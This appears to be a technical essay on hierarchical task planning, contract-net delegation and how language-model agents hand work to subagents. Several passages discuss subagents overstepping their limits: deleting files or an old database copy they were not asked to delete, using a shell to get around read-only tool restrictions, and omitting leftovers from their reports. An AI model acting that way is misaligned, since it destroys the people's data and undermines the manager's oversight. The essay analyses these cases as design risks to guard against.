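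Between these extremes, one measure of difficulty is the network's width, the largest number of tasks with no order between any two of them. Brand and colleagues ignore tasks that have no ordering constraints, since these are easy to account for. A program can check a plan by tracking how far each chain of ordered tasks has progressed. If a plan of a hundred actions consists of five chains of twenty, there are $21^5$, or about four million, combinations to consider. If it consists of twenty chains of five, there are $6^{20}$, or about four quadrillion. Verification takes polynomial time for any fixed width, but the exponent grows with the width, and Brand and colleagues give evidence that no algorithm can avoid this.

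A network can have a large width and still be easy. If the record move had a hundred separate conversions, all after the export and before the check, its width would be 100, but hardly any of the order would be in doubt. Brand and colleagues also use the vertex cover number, the smallest number of tasks such that every direct ordering constraint involves at least one of them. Here it is three, because each constraint involves the export, the check or the switch-over. The running time of their algorithm for this measure is exponential only in the vertex cover number, so more conversions wouldn't raise the exponent.

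They apply the same measures to plan existence, but only when the number of reachable states has a fixed limit. Without that limit, finding an executable order is hard even if there are no ordering constraints. With the limit, it is still NP-complete for separate chains, even with five kinds of action and four states. They also give conditions under which their fast algorithms extend to networks with compound tasks, and show that all of these conditions are needed.

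### Hard classes and ordinary jobs

The HTNs in these hardness proofs encode domino puzzles, Petri nets and computers with enormous memories. The proofs don't show how common such problems are or whether solving them would be useful. The record move belongs to a NEXPTIME-complete class of problems, but it is simple enough to plan by hand.

An HTN can also belong to several classes at once. Dekker and Behnke found that five problem sets from the 2023 International Planning Competition meet a slightly relaxed version of one of their ACKERMANN-complete restrictions. But all five are also totally ordered, so plan existence for them is in EXPTIME, which makes them far easier than the first restriction alone would suggest.

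NP-completeness can be useful, because researchers have spent decades improving SAT solvers, programs that look for true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of conditions. These programs often solve large practical problems, even though they can be very slow in the worst case. *Tracking Branches in Trees* cites the NP-completeness of verification as a reason to translate HTN planning into such a list of conditions. Its planner then benefits whenever someone builds a better solver.

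Even a problem in a favourable class may take a long time to solve, because its description may be very long. A planner that needs a separate task name for every possible batch of customer records must write out millions of tasks before it starts to search. If only one record is damaged, nearly all of those tasks will be irrelevant to the plan.

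## What changes when a contractor divides its task again?

Nobody has to write out millions of possible tasks in advance if each contractor works out only its own part. A contractor can choose a method for the task it has won, as an HTN planner would, and then announce the subtasks as their manager. Every agent in the delegation chain follows the same procedure:

```
perform(task t):
    if t is primitive: execute t, report to t's manager, stop
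    choose a method for t
    repeat until every subtask is complete:
        announce the subtasks whose predecessors are complete
        award each one to a bidder, which runs perform on it
        collect the reports
    report to t's manager
```

Suppose agent C wins "convert R" in the record move. It finds that the formats in the file don't match, so it chooses the split method, splits the file and announces the conversions of the two halves. Other agents may win both conversions. In Smith's simulator a node can also award a subtask to itself, so C might convert half $A$ while another agent converts half $B$.

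The order of the tasks still applies to their subtasks, but it now depends on when agents send their reports. An HTN planner copies the constraint "check after conversion" onto every subtask of the conversion. In the contract net, the record-moving agent has no information about those subtasks. It waits for C's final report before it announces the check, and C waits for reports on both halves before it sends that report. If C reported as soon as it had awarded the two halves, the record-moving agent would announce the check too early, and nothing in the contract net would prevent this.

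Roboticists have built systems that combine the two models. Zlot and Stentz (2003), in *Market-based Multirobot Coordination Using Task Abstraction*, extended a market for robots so that it distributes tasks at several levels of a task tree, and tested it on a simulated reconnaissance mission. Doherty, Heintz and Landén (2011), in *A Delegation-Based Architecture for Collaborative Robotics*, describe a system for unmanned aircraft in emergencies, which they tested in simulation and on real aircraft. An aircraft with a goal first checks whether it can reach the goal with its own abilities and resources. If it can't, it looks for another agent that can, and that agent may delegate in turn.

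### A plan that nobody knows in full

The alternative is for one planner to decompose the whole move first and give out only primitive tasks.

| | One planner decomposes everything first | Each contractor decomposes its own part |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | The planner needs methods for every compound task | A contractor needs methods only for the tasks it bids on |
| State of the world | The planner predicts it for every step | Each contractor observes it when its part starts |
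| Whole plan | The planner has it before anyone acts | No agent has it |
| A method that can't work | The planner backtracks before any records move | A contractor may find out after others have acted |
| Cost | The planner can add up the bids for all the actions | A contractor may bid before it knows what its subcontractors will charge |

The conversion can be planned in advance only if the planner already knows that the export file contains two formats, and an agent might only learn this by opening the file. In *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, Falcone and Castelfranchi give a basic reason for leaving part of the planning to the contractor, which is that the manager often lacks the local, up-to-date knowledge a complete plan would require.

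The contractor usually doesn't know the manager's other plans either. Falcone and Castelfranchi point out that the two can therefore carry out a plan "that nobody knows fully", although at least one agent knows each part. With a single planner, anyone who read the seven-action plan could see that it left three files of customer data behind. Now the record-moving agent knows about the export file, and C knows about the two half-files. If C's report doesn't mention the half-files, the record-moving agent may delete the export file and wrongly conclude that it has cleaned up everything.

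### Handing over a plan or a goal

How much of the plan a manager leaves open is one of several choices it makes when it delegates. Castelfranchi and Falcone (1998), in *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems*, also distinguish whether the contractor may delegate further, who checks the work, and how far the contractor's help goes. In their later paper, they define a task as a pair

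$$\tau = (\alpha, g)$$

of an action $\alpha$ and its result $g$. In closed delegation, the manager specifies the action completely and the contractor only executes it. In open delegation, the manager specifies an abstract action or just a result, and the contractor works out the rest.

In HTN terms, a manager making a closed delegation hands over primitive tasks, such as "split R, run the bulk converter on A, then run it on B". In an open delegation, the manager can hand over the compound task "move the records" together with the company's methods, and the contractor may then choose only among permitted decompositions. The manager can instead hand over a bare goal, such as "the applications use the new copy and the old copy is gone", and the contractor may then use any plan that reaches it, including one that skips the check. A manager that wants a contractor to plan freely within limits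 should therefore delegate a compound task. But a subagent that receives only the written instruction "move the records" can read it as a compound task or as a bare goal. Falcone and Castelfranchi expect conflicts when the two sides interpret a task at different levels of detail.

A manager can also leave the timing open. If it writes "delete the old copy when it is safe", the contractor decides what counts as safe. Even a closed delegation leaves some discretion to an autonomous agent, because the agent must at least monitor and adjust its own actions.

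Contractors may do more than the manager asked, or something else. Falcone and Castelfranchi classify this behaviour by level of help, and the levels fit the record move well:

| Level | What the contractor does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Literal help | Exactly the delegated task | C converts the file |
| Overhelp | The task and more | C also deletes the leftover files |
| Critical help | The same result by another plan | C writes its own converter |
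| Hyper-critical help | Something else in the manager's interest | The agent told to delete the old copy keeps it, because the law requires the company to retain it |

All of these contractors mean well, but they may not know what the rest of the plan needs. Suppose the record-moving agent intended to keep the export file as a fallback after deleting the old copy. If C deletes the file while tidying up, the company loses its last copy in the original format. According to Falcone and Castelfranchi, an agent that can solve problems for itself is more useful, but it is also more likely to produce something the manager didn't expect. Each further open delegation in a chain gives another agent this freedom. Doherty and colleagues let the manager attach constraints to a task, such as limits on time and resources, and forbid the contractor to delegate it further.

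### The size of the tree

Suppose agents divide each task into four subtasks, over three levels. The first agent delegates 4 tasks, its contractors delegate 16, and their contractors delegate 64, for a total of 84. The last 64 are leaves, meaning tasks that an agent executes directly.

If a manager sends each announcement to ten agents separately, receives three bids, makes one award and gets one report, each task takes 15 messages and the whole job takes 1,260. If a broadcast counted as one message, the total would be 504. The traffic is spread across 21 managers (the first agent and the 20 contractors that divide their tasks), and each handles 60 messages. A fourth level would raise the total to 5,100 messages for 340 tasks, but each manager would still handle 60. Smith wanted to avoid bottlenecks, and his design works well in this respect.

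These figures assume that contractors bid first and look for subcontractors afterwards. A careful contractor might collect its subcontractors' bids before it makes its own, so that it knows the job's cost and whether anyone can do it. If all three bidders for every task did this, the number of announced tasks would grow from 84 to

$$4 + (4 \times 3 \times 4) + (48 \times 3 \times 4) = 628,$$

because two of every three bidders would line up subcontractors and then lose. The job would take 8,332 messages. Doherty and colleagues treat the search for a group of agents that can do a complex task together as a constraint problem, and check partial assignments for consistency as the delegation proceeds.

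Reliability also falls as the tree grows. If the job needs all 64 leaves to succeed, and each succeeds independently 99% of the time, the whole job succeeds with probability $0.99^{64}$, or about 53%. If each of the 20 contractors in between also fails independently 1% of the time, for instance when combining results, the probability drops to about 43%.

Retries help a great deal if someone detects the failures. With perfect detection and one retry, a leaf fails only if both attempts fail, which has a probability of 0.01%. The table shows the chance that all 64 leaves succeed when managers detect only some of the failures.

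| Share of failures detected | Chance that all leaves succeed |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Half | 72% |
| Nine in ten | 93% |
| All | 99.4% |

Retries add little work, since on average fewer than one leaf per job fails the first time. Most of the effort goes into checking 64 results. According to Falcone and Castelfranchi, the manager can do the checking itself, leave it to the contractor, give it to a third agent, or do without it. The 99.4% figure holds only if the check catches every error.

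### Failures with a common cause

The calculation also assumes that the leaves are independent, which is hard to believe here. All the exports may use the same connection to the old provider. All the leaves under one contractor depend on how that contractor understood its own task. If the same language model runs every leaf with nearly the same instruction, a mistake it makes in one may well recur in the others.

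If leaf failures are not independent, an average failure rate of 1% per leaf does not determine the success rate of the whole job. If no two leaves ever failed in the same run, 64% of runs would include a failure and the job would succeed only 36% of the time. If the leaves always failed together, the job would succeed 99% of the time. Shared causes can therefore raise the first attempt's success rate above the 53% expected under independence. But they also make retries less useful, because whatever caused the first failure may still be there. If all leaves fail together and the cause persists, the success rate stays at 99% even with a retry.

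A less extreme case shows the same effect. Each of the four contractors on the first level is responsible for 16 leaves. Suppose each has a 0.5% chance of misunderstanding its task, which spoils all 16, and each leaf also has a 0.5% chance of an independent slip. A leaf still fails about 1% of the time, and the whole job now succeeds 71% of the time at the first attempt. If a retry corrects the slips but repeats the misunderstandings, the success rate rises to 98%. The remaining risk of about 2% is more than three times the risk calculated by assuming that leaves fail independently.

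Misunderstandings are also harder to detect than slips. A contractor might read 03/04 as 4 March when the old provider meant 3 April, and pass this reading on in its instructions. Every leaf would then produce valid dates, and the contractor would find nothing wrong because it would check them against its own reading. A third agent would catch the error only if it compared the results with the original records without relying on the contractor's instructions.

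### What makes delegation end

These calculations apply only if delegation stops after three levels, and the contract net has no rule that makes it stop. Smith doesn't require a subtask to be smaller than the task it came from. C could announce the entire conversion, the winner could announce it again, and so on, without any agent breaking the protocol or converting a record.

Sandholm's pricing rule prevents the simplest form of endless delegation, because each contract must lower the total cost and a fixed group of agents can't keep lowering it forever. But an agent that starts a new subagent with a written instruction doesn't have to show that doing so lowers anyone's costs.

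A delegation tree is finite if each agent starts only finitely many others and no chain of managers and contractors is endless. The simplest way to guarantee that chains end is a fixed depth limit. Each award carries a number one lower than the manager's own, and an agent that receives zero must do the work itself. Ordinary software can enforce this without interpreting the task, and some agent products have such a setting. But the limit doesn't depend on the job. With a limit of three, three agents could each pass on the whole record move unchanged, and the fourth would have to do everything alone. A depth limit also doesn't restrict width, so a single agent could still start thousands of subagents.

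A designer can instead rank the types of task and allow each task to lead only to types of lower rank. This is the acyclic case of HTN planning, where every series of decompositions ends. For instance, a "move" agent might start "export" agents, and these might start "country export" agents, which aren't allowed to start any. Software can enforce the ranking by checking only the type names, so the chain ends at a "country export" agent even if that agent gets the wrong instruction. However, the ranking must exist in advance, and it excludes some useful recursion. An agent that splits a batch of unknown size can't pass the halves to agents of its own type unless the type includes the size.

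Alford and colleagues allow one exception to the ranking, which covers passing on a whole task. In their less strict version, a task may lead to another of the same rank if that other task is the method's only subtask. Such methods can form a loop, but the loop never increases the number of tasks. Because a program can inspect all the methods at once, it can remove the loop in polynomial time by giving each task in it all the methods that lead out of it, which leaves the possible plans unchanged. In a delegation chain, each agent may see only its own manager and contractors, so the agents may not notice the loop, and each pass around it takes more messages and work.

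### Keeping some work back

In *LCM*, Ehrlich and Blackman (2026) propose a rule that needs neither ranks nor a depth limit. LCM, short for Lossless Context Management, is a memory system for language-model agents. It stores every message of a session unchanged, and when the model's input gets too long, it replaces older messages with summaries that point to the originals. LCM is part of Volt, a coding agent whose subagents return only a final answer, which saves space in the manager's input. Ehrlich and Blackman noticed that an agent could give its whole task to a subagent with an identical instruction, and that the subagent could do the same.

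Under Ehrlich and Blackman's scope-reduction rule, a subagent that wants to start another must fill in two fields, one for the work it is handing over and one for the work it will still do itself. If it can't name any work it is keeping, the software rejects the call with an instruction to do the task directly. They argue that every delegation must therefore reduce the caller's responsibility, so the recursion is well-founded and has to end in direct execution.

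A relation is well-founded if no chain can descend for ever. The usual way to prove that a recursion ends is to assign each task a size $\mu$, which must be a whole number of at least zero, and to show that

$$\mu(\text{delegated task}) < \mu(\text{original task})$$

at every step. The scope-reduction rule requires something different, namely that the caller keeps some work. Delegation itself creates work that the caller can keep. An agent could write "handed over: move the records; kept: review the result". It has named some retained work, but the delegated task is the entire original task. Its subagent could write the same, and so could every agent after it, each waiting to review a result that never arrives.

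Even making each task truly smaller doesn't guarantee that delegation ends unless there is a smallest possible task. A writing task can always lose another small piece, such as formatting a heading, just as a fraction can be halved forever without reaching zero. The rule also depends on a model describing its own intentions in ordinary language. Ehrlich and Blackman don't explain how the software decides whether a description names real work, or whether anything later checks that the caller did it.

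The rule exempts the first agent and read-only exploration agents. Both exemptions are harmless, because the first agent appears only once in any chain and exploration agents can't start subagents. The exemption for parallel work is more serious. One of Volt's tools starts a subagent for every item in a list, and these subagents can use the same tool. A list whose only item is "move the records" would pass on the whole task, and the recipient could make the same list. Ehrlich and Blackman report that nested use of this tool has not led to infinite recursion, and suggest this is because each level works on smaller units. That is probably true of sensible lists, but the tool doesn't require the units to get smaller.

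Ehrlich and Blackman also saw no runaway delegation in their evaluation, and conclude that the rule is sufficient in practice. The evaluation used OOLONG, which tests whether a system can answer questions about a long text by classifying and counting many items. With the same underlying model, Volt scored 74.8 on average and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code scored 70.3. Ehrlich and Blackman attribute Volt's advantage on long texts to a tool that sends each item to the model in a separate call. Such a call can't start a subagent, so the test may have given long delegation chains little chance to form. The result is therefore only weak evidence that delegation will end, although it is good evidence for the memory system. The rule probably makes an agent less likely to copy its instruction to a subagent word for word, but it doesn't guarantee termination.

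For some tasks, software could ensure that each delegated task is smaller than the caller's. If every export task lists the customer numbers it covers, a program can check that each delegated list is a strict subset of the caller's. The list is finite, so the chain must end. But with two million customers, the chain could be two million agents long if each agent kept one customer and delegated the rest. If every delegated list had to be at most half as long as the caller's, no chain could have more than 20 handovers. For a task without countable parts, such as finding out why a record is damaged, the software needs some other number that falls at every step, such as a depth limit or a share of a fixed spending limit.

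## Can a manager approve a plan before its subtasks are worked out?

Even a finite delegation tree can take a long time to plan in full, and a manager may want its contractors to start before every agent below them has planned its part. The manager then has to judge a plan in which some tasks are still compound.

### Two sound plans that fail together

Suppose the company switched its applications to the new copy before anyone had checked it. The record-moving agent then awards the two remaining jobs at the same time. Agent D is to check the new copy, and agent E is to close the account with the old provider. D plans to compare every record with the old copy, while E plans to delete the old copy and then cancel the account.

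Either plan would succeed if its contractor worked alone. But if E deletes the old copy while D is halfway through, D can't finish the check, and the company can't repair any errors in the remaining records. Whoever wrote the method for the move didn't specify an order for the two jobs, because the name "wind down the account" doesn't indicate a deletion. The deletion appears only in E's plan, which the record-moving agent hasn't seen.

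Even with both plans, an agent using the simple model of preconditions and effects would miss part of this problem. That model treats actions as instantaneous, so it requires the old copy to exist only when the check starts. *Abstract Reasoning for Planning and Coordination* (Clement, Durfee and Barrett, 2007) extends HTNs with actions that take time and conditions that must hold throughout an action, so deleting the old copy one second into the check counts as a conflict.

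### Summarising everything a task might do

Clement and his co-authors let a manager find such conflicts without working out the subtasks. They attach a summary to each compound task, which lists the conditions the task must or may need and the effects it must or may have. A program derives the summaries from the bottom of the hierarchy upwards. If a task $t$ has several alternative methods $m$, the rule is essentially

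$$must(t) = \bigcap_m must(m), \qquad may(t) = \bigcup_m may(m).$$

A condition is certain if every method involves it, and possible if at least one does.

When a method has several subtasks, the program leaves out of the summary any need that one subtask always meets for another. For example, when an agent converts $R$ by splitting it, the converter needs files for the two halves, but the split creates them, so the task needs only the file for $R$ from outside. Effects stay in the summary unless another subtask undoes them, so the summary of "convert R" would include "may leave files A and B behind". The record-moving agent could then arrange to delete these half-files even if its contractor didn't report them.

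Now suppose D and E each have two methods. D can compare the new copy with the old copy or with the export file. E can delete the old copy and cancel the account, or move the account to a cheap read-only plan that keeps the old copy.

| | Check the new copy | Wind down the old account |
|---|---|---|
| Must need | New copy | Open account |
| May need | Old copy, export file | Old copy |
| Must cause | New copy is checked | Old account accepts no more changes |
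| May cause | Nothing else | Old copy no longer exists |

E may conflict with D, because E may delete the old copy and D may need it. The conflict occurs in only one of the four combinations of methods, and only if E deletes the copy before D has finished.

Clement and colleagues define two tests for a set of tasks and the constraints on their order. *CanAnyWay* is true if the tasks succeed whichever methods the agents choose and however they time their actions within the constraints. *MightSomeWay* is true if the tasks might succeed with at least one choice of methods and timing. A manager can approve a plan if *CanAnyWay* is true and reject it if *MightSomeWay* is false. If neither condition holds, the manager has to add restrictions or request more detail.

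D and E's tasks satisfy *MightSomeWay* but not *CanAnyWay*. The record-moving agent could make E wait until D has finished, which takes longer but leaves both contractors free to choose their methods. It could instead let them work at the same time and forbid E to delete the old copy, or forbid D to rely on it. Any of these restrictions would make *CanAnyWay* true. But if E had to go first, and all its methods deleted the old copy while all of D's needed it, the plan would fail *MightSomeWay*, and the agent could reject it without further detail.

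Summaries can also cover quantities. Clement and colleagues describe a Mars rover with three routes to its destination. One never draws more than 4 watts, and the other two peak at 6. Before anyone picks a route, a planner can reject the trip if only 3 watts are available and approve it if 6 are. With 4 watts, whether the trip is feasible depends on the route.

Summaries lose some information. In a factory example from the same paper, a part called H always requires machine M2, but the summary lists M2 only as something the task may need from outside. The program derives each summary from the summaries one level below, and those don't record which conditions occur together. Keeping track of the combinations would mean solving the planning problem itself. Because the summaries leave out these combinations, an unworkable plan can pass the simple check for *MightSomeWay*, and the coordinator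 finds the problem only at a lower level. Approvals are still reliable, as long as the summaries are correct.

### What early approval saves and costs

The factory has three agents with separate plans for production, maintenance and stock, which share machines and transport vehicles. A coordinator found three solutions at different levels of detail:

| Solution | Computing time | Completion time of the factory's work |
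|---|---|---|
| Whole plans, one after another | 1.9 seconds | 210 |
| Some overlap, at an intermediate level | 69 seconds | 180 |
| More overlap, at a lower level | 667 seconds | 170 |

The coarsest solution took very little computing and left the agents free to choose how to do their jobs, but only one of them could work at a time. The most detailed solution took about 350 times as much computing, eleven minutes in all, and let the agents finish the work 19% sooner. The extra computing is worthwhile if the work is long enough that this saves a week, but not if it saves only a minute.

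The saving comes from having fewer tasks to arrange. If each task has $b$ subtasks, there are $b^i$ tasks at level $i$, and the number of arrangements a coordinator may have to consider grows roughly as

$$k^{\,b^i}$$

for some constant $k$. For the earlier delegation tree, with 4 tasks at the top level and 64 at the bottom, even $k = 2$ means 16 arrangements at the top and about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ at the bottom. In the worst case, checking a single arrangement is no cheaper at the top, because a high-level summary may contain all the conditions from the levels below.

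At worst, computing the summaries takes time proportional to the square of the hierarchy's size. For a tree of 85 tasks with three conditions each, that is around 65,000 basic steps, and a company can compute the summaries once for a whole library of methods. Summaries of quantities can require far more computation if a task has many overlapping subtasks. The procedure assumes that every task has a finite expansion, so it doesn't cover methods with unlimited recursion.

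Clement and colleagues tested the approach on 24 problems in which vehicles had to evacuate people along single-lane roads without meeting head-on. For most problems, their search examined between a tenth and a hundredth as many partial plans as two earlier methods. Within a limit of 3,500 partial plans, though, it found the best solution for 13 problems, while the earlier methods did so for 12 and 3. They counted partial plans rather than time to keep differences in programming from distorting the comparison, but this count leaves out the extra work of handling summaries. In another test, with teams of Mars rovers, summaries often led to a quick solution at a high level, but they could make the scheduler noticeably slower when the only solutions were deep in the hierarchy.

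The evidence that summaries reduce message traffic is weaker. In the factory, requesting them one task at a time took nine messages and 8,708 bytes, while sending everything at once took three messages and 16,268 bytes. On any ordinary network, sending everything at once would have been faster. The summaries hardly shrank towards the top of the hierarchy because the agents' tasks mostly used different resources. The large savings come from a calculation for a hypothetical hierarchy with ten levels, three subtasks per task and a solution at level five. With a one-second delay per message and a transfer rate of 100 kilobytes per second, sending everything would take 41 minutes, requesting summaries one task at a time about six minutes, and requesting them two levels at a time 40 seconds.

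### Plans that a planner can always complete

*The Downward Refinement Property* (Bacchus and Yang, 1991) defines a condition under which a manager can approve an abstract plan without having to withdraw it later. A hierarchy has the downward refinement property if, whenever a concrete solution exists, a planner can complete every abstract solution without changing it.

They study planners in the style of ABSTRIPS, an early hierarchical planner. Such a planner first ignores some preconditions, solves the easier problem, and then inserts actions to meet the preconditions it ignored. In the record move, it might first ignore the requirement that the formats in a batch match. "Export, run the bulk converter on R, check, switch over, delete" is then a sound abstract plan. But no action the planner could insert makes the formats match, so it has to give up this plan and find one that splits the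 file. This hierarchy lacks the property because a concrete solution exists but the planner can't complete one of the abstract solutions.

If a manager has to abandon an abstract plan after awarding its tasks, it must cancel the contracts, and a contractor may already have deleted something.

Bacchus and Yang, in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, call the property a strong requirement that hierarchies often don't meet in practice. They therefore model what happens when a planner can complete only some abstract plans. Suppose each plan has $B$ possible refinements at the next level, and each of these is workable with independent probability $p$. Let $q_j$ be the chance that no series of workable refinements extends $j$ levels down. Then $q_0 = 0$ and

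$$q_j = (1 - p + p\,q_{j-1})^B.$$

Suppose each plan has three refinements and there are five levels to go. The chance that a workable plan at the top leads to at least one workable plan at the bottom is then 99.9% for $p = 0.9$, 77% for $p = 0.5$ and 5% for $p = 0.2$. At $p = 0.2$, a manager that commits to a plan at the top will almost always have to withdraw.

Earlier analyses predicted exponential savings from hierarchies, but they assumed that planners never need to withdraw an abstract plan. In experiments with two planners, Bacchus and Yang found that abstraction sped up the search only when most abstract plans could be completed, and sometimes slowed it down otherwise. A later paper, *Abstracting Abstraction in Search with Applications to Planning*, also names backtracking between levels as a typical reason abstraction slows search. Bacchus and Yang give conditions which guarantee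 that a planner never has to withdraw an abstract plan, and a program can check them in polynomial time. The conditions are not necessary, so a hierarchy that fails the check may still have this property.

The property guarantees nothing if no concrete solution exists. If one damaged record makes the whole conversion impossible, a planner may still find a convincing abstract plan, even in a hierarchy that has the property. A manager that wants to approve a plan in advance therefore needs evidence that that plan will work.

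### Bounds on where a task can end

Marthi, Russell and Wolfe's angelic semantics can provide such evidence. It describes a high-level action, such as a compound task, by the set of states in which it can end. Let $R(s,t)$ be the set of states that an agent can reach from state $s$ by some way of carrying out task $t$. This set can be too large to list, so the planner uses a smaller and a larger set that are easier to describe:

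$$R^-(s,t) \subseteq R(s,t) \subseteq R^+(s,t).$$

The agent can reach every state in $R^-$ and no state outside $R^+$. If $R^-$ contains a goal state, the planner can commit to the task before decomposing it. If $R^+$ contains none, it can reject the task. Otherwise it has to decompose the task. For a plan with several tasks, the planner calculates the sets one task after another. Any plan it accepts this way has a working refinement, so these plans have the downward refinement property by definition.

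The semantics is "angelic" because it assumes that whoever chooses the method will choose in the planner's interest. This is reasonable when the planner makes the later choices itself, but less so when a contractor makes them. Suppose the record-moving agent considers having E wind down the account before D checks the new copy, which D can only do by comparing it with the old one. An angelic planner would accept this plan because E can keep the old copy by moving the account to the read-only plan. But E may not know about the check and may delete the old copy.

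The record-moving agent can avoid this by restricting E to the read-only plan. If it leaves the choice to E, it should require every state in $R^+$ to be acceptable, not just one state in $R^-$. This stricter test resembles *CanAnyWay*, but it covers only the states in which tasks end. If E deleted the old copy and later restored it, the final state would look harmless even though D's check had failed in the meantime. For tasks that run at the same time, the manager needs to know which conditions must hold throughout an action, and Clement and colleagues' summaries include these.

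Planners can put similar bounds on cost. *Admissible Abstractions for Near-optimal Task and Motion Planning* (2018) applies the idea to robots with an algorithm called Angelic A\*, which reformulates an earlier one by Marthi and colleagues. It searches through abstract plans, guided by a lower bound on each plan's cost. If every action's lower bound is above zero, the algorithm finds the best refinement of the top-level task in a finite number of steps. A plan that the given hierarchy cannot produce may still have a lower cost.

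### Methods the manager has never seen

Summaries and angelic bounds are useful for approval only if they cover everything the contractor might do. Downward refinement likewise depends on a correct model of the detailed actions. If a summary omits a possible deletion, the manager approves a plan that can destroy the records. If $R^-$ contains a state that the contractor can't reach, the planner may commit to a plan that can't work.

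Recent work on logical models of action has the same requirement. *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2024) calls an abstraction sound if the abstract and detailed models correspond closely enough that an agent can plan in the abstract model and carry out the plan in the detailed one. It also defines complete abstractions, in which every action possible in the abstract model, including events outside the agent's control, can happen in the detailed one. The paper gives necessary and sufficient conditions for verifying both, but applying them requires a model of the detailed actions as well as the abstract ones.

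A language-model agent may not have a fixed set of methods to summarise. If D finds comparing two million records too slow, it might write a script that locks the old database during the comparison, even though none of its listed methods does this. The manager's test covers only the listed methods, so it would still find no conflict, and E might then be unable to cancel the account.

The manager could require D to submit a summary of each new method before using it. The manager would then have to recompute only the summaries of the tasks above the change, which is quick. But the summary has to describe the script correctly, and deriving one from arbitrary code is much harder than combining the stated effects of known actions. The manager could also assume that an unknown method may change anything. This is safe, but the manager could then approve almost no two tasks to run at the same time.

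The manager can get a better bound from the contractor's tools, which can stay fixed even when its methods change. If D can access the old provider only through a tool that reads records without locking or changing them, no script it writes can lock the database through that tool. The manager can then summarise the tools instead of the methods, as long as the summary includes the tools of any agents D can delegate to and something, such as permissions, enforces the limits. If D had a tool that runs any database command, the summary would have to include "may delete the old copy", even if D only intended to count the records.

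## How do language-model agents delegate, and when does it help?

In most language-model agent systems, the manager writes an instruction, and the software around the model starts a new subagent to carry it out. No agent announces the task or bids on it. In contract-net terms, this is a directed contract with a newly created node.

Smith needed bidding because his network had a fixed set of processors, and a node with a task had to find an idle one. A manager that can start new copies of a model doesn't have this problem, and copies with the same tools would make nearly identical bids. But bids also gave Smith's manager information about each contractor's abilities before any work began. A subagent starts work without bidding, so the manager has to judge from the result whether the subagent suited the task.

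Agents usually start a subagent to save space in their context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. Every file an agent opens uses up some of that space. *Create custom subagents*, part of Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, recommends a subagent for side jobs that would fill the main conversation with search results, logs or files that nobody will need again. The subagent reads these in its own window and returns a summary. For example, the record-moving agent could have a subagent read the new provider's manual and report only how to format a customer record.

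### Who decides to delegate

Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, compared the source code of 13 open-source coding agents. Five of them can start subagents, and no two do it in the same way. The table describes four of the five. (The other, Cline, has two simple delegation tools.)

| Agent | How a subagent starts | What the software adds |
|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | The model calls a tool, and has others to message, wait for, resume and close the subagent | It removes these tools at the depth limit |
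| OpenCode | The model chooses a role, such as planning or exploring | It fixes the tools for each role |
| OpenHands | The manager's controller creates another controller | It records the delegation in the same history as every other action |
| Gemini CLI | A separate loop runs for the subagent | It sets a turn limit and a deadline, then allows one last turn to produce a result |

The code of Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, lets the model decide when to use the delegation tools, but the product has restricted this choice. According to OpenAI's *Subagents* documentation, as of June 2026, Codex starts subagents only when the user explicitly asks for them. Later that month, *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026) described a new "proactive" mode, in which Codex may also start them on its own if it judges delegation useful.

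Claude Code already worked more like the proactive mode. A user can define a subagent for a recurring job, such as reviewing code for security problems, and Claude then delegates to it whenever a task matches its description, according to Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*. When OpenAI made Codex's subagents generally available in March 2026, Willison, in *Use subagents and custom agents in Codex*, found them very similar to Claude Code's. However, the two products differed in who decides whether to delegate.

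The description serves the same purpose as Smith's eligibility specification, but the manager now does the matching. Each node in the contract net compared the manager's conditions with its own equipment, whereas the manager in Claude Code compares the task with a short text that someone wrote about the subagent, perhaps months earlier. If the company's subagent for database queries is described as "handles database work", the record-moving agent may well give it the deletion.

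### Which tools the subagent gets

Two of Claude Code's built-in subagents, one for exploring a codebase and one for researching a plan, have read-only tools. A third, for general work, gets every tool available to subagents. In Codex, a subagent inherits the manager's sandbox, the set of operating-system limits on what it can access, but the user can restrict individual subagents further.

Taking away a subagent's editing tools doesn't prevent it from changing files if it still has a shell and nothing blocks its commands. OpenCode's planning subagent can't use the file-editing tools on most files, and its exploring subagent has no writing tools by default, but both can use a shell, which runs whatever command the model types. Another agent in Rombaut's study, mini-swe-agent, edits files using a shell as its only tool. OpenCode can ask the user for approval, but it doesn't run commands in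 a sandbox. If the record-moving agent sent an exploring subagent to count the old records, and the shell had access to the database password, the subagent could also delete them.

### Decompositions written on the way

An HTN planner chooses from methods that someone wrote in advance, while language-model agents usually write their own decompositions as they work. The closest thing to an HTN in Rombaut's study is Prometheus, an agent that repairs reported bugs. Its programmers laid out the steps as a graph, with smaller graphs nested at least four levels deep. Someone can read the whole graph before the agent starts, which isn't possible when the model decides each step as it goes. Different steps get different tools. For example, the step that verifies a repair can run commands but has no editing tool.

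*SearchSwarm* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this more flexible sort for web research. Like the research system Anthropic described in 2025, it has a main agent that sends out subagents in parallel and combines their reports. The main agent reads the reports before deciding what to look for next, so the decomposition isn't complete until the job is finished.

A subagent in this system sees only the brief that the main agent writes, and the main agent sees only the final report. Lan and colleagues found that subagents given only a bare instruction tended to search aimlessly or repeat work the main agent had already done, so they require the main agent to explain why the subtask matters, what it already knows, what is still uncertain and which approaches have failed. In the record move, a good brief for the conversion would include the old provider's change of format.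 Smith kept his task abstraction short to limit message traffic, but in this system a few more sentences can save the subagent many searches.

The model can also write the decomposition as a program. Lumer, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, studied agents that do this for long documents. In their example, the main agent handles a document with 1,772 entries by writing a script that starts one subagent per entry and collects the answers in a file. For five entries or fewer, it uses ordinary tool calls. Each subagent is a complete agent with its own files and tools, so it can write another such script. Lumer and colleagues note that Claude Code has a similar feature, and Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, says this feature can run at most a thousand copies of the agent in a single run.

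A program orders subtasks through ordinary control flow. In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) gave their agents a Python function that starts a subagent and returns its result. If the program waits for the export to finish before it calls the function for the conversion, the two run in order. If it starts twenty country exports and then waits for all of them, they run in parallel. The program has the same role as the ordering $\prec$ in an HTN method, but it covers only one agent's subtasks, and no author has approved it.

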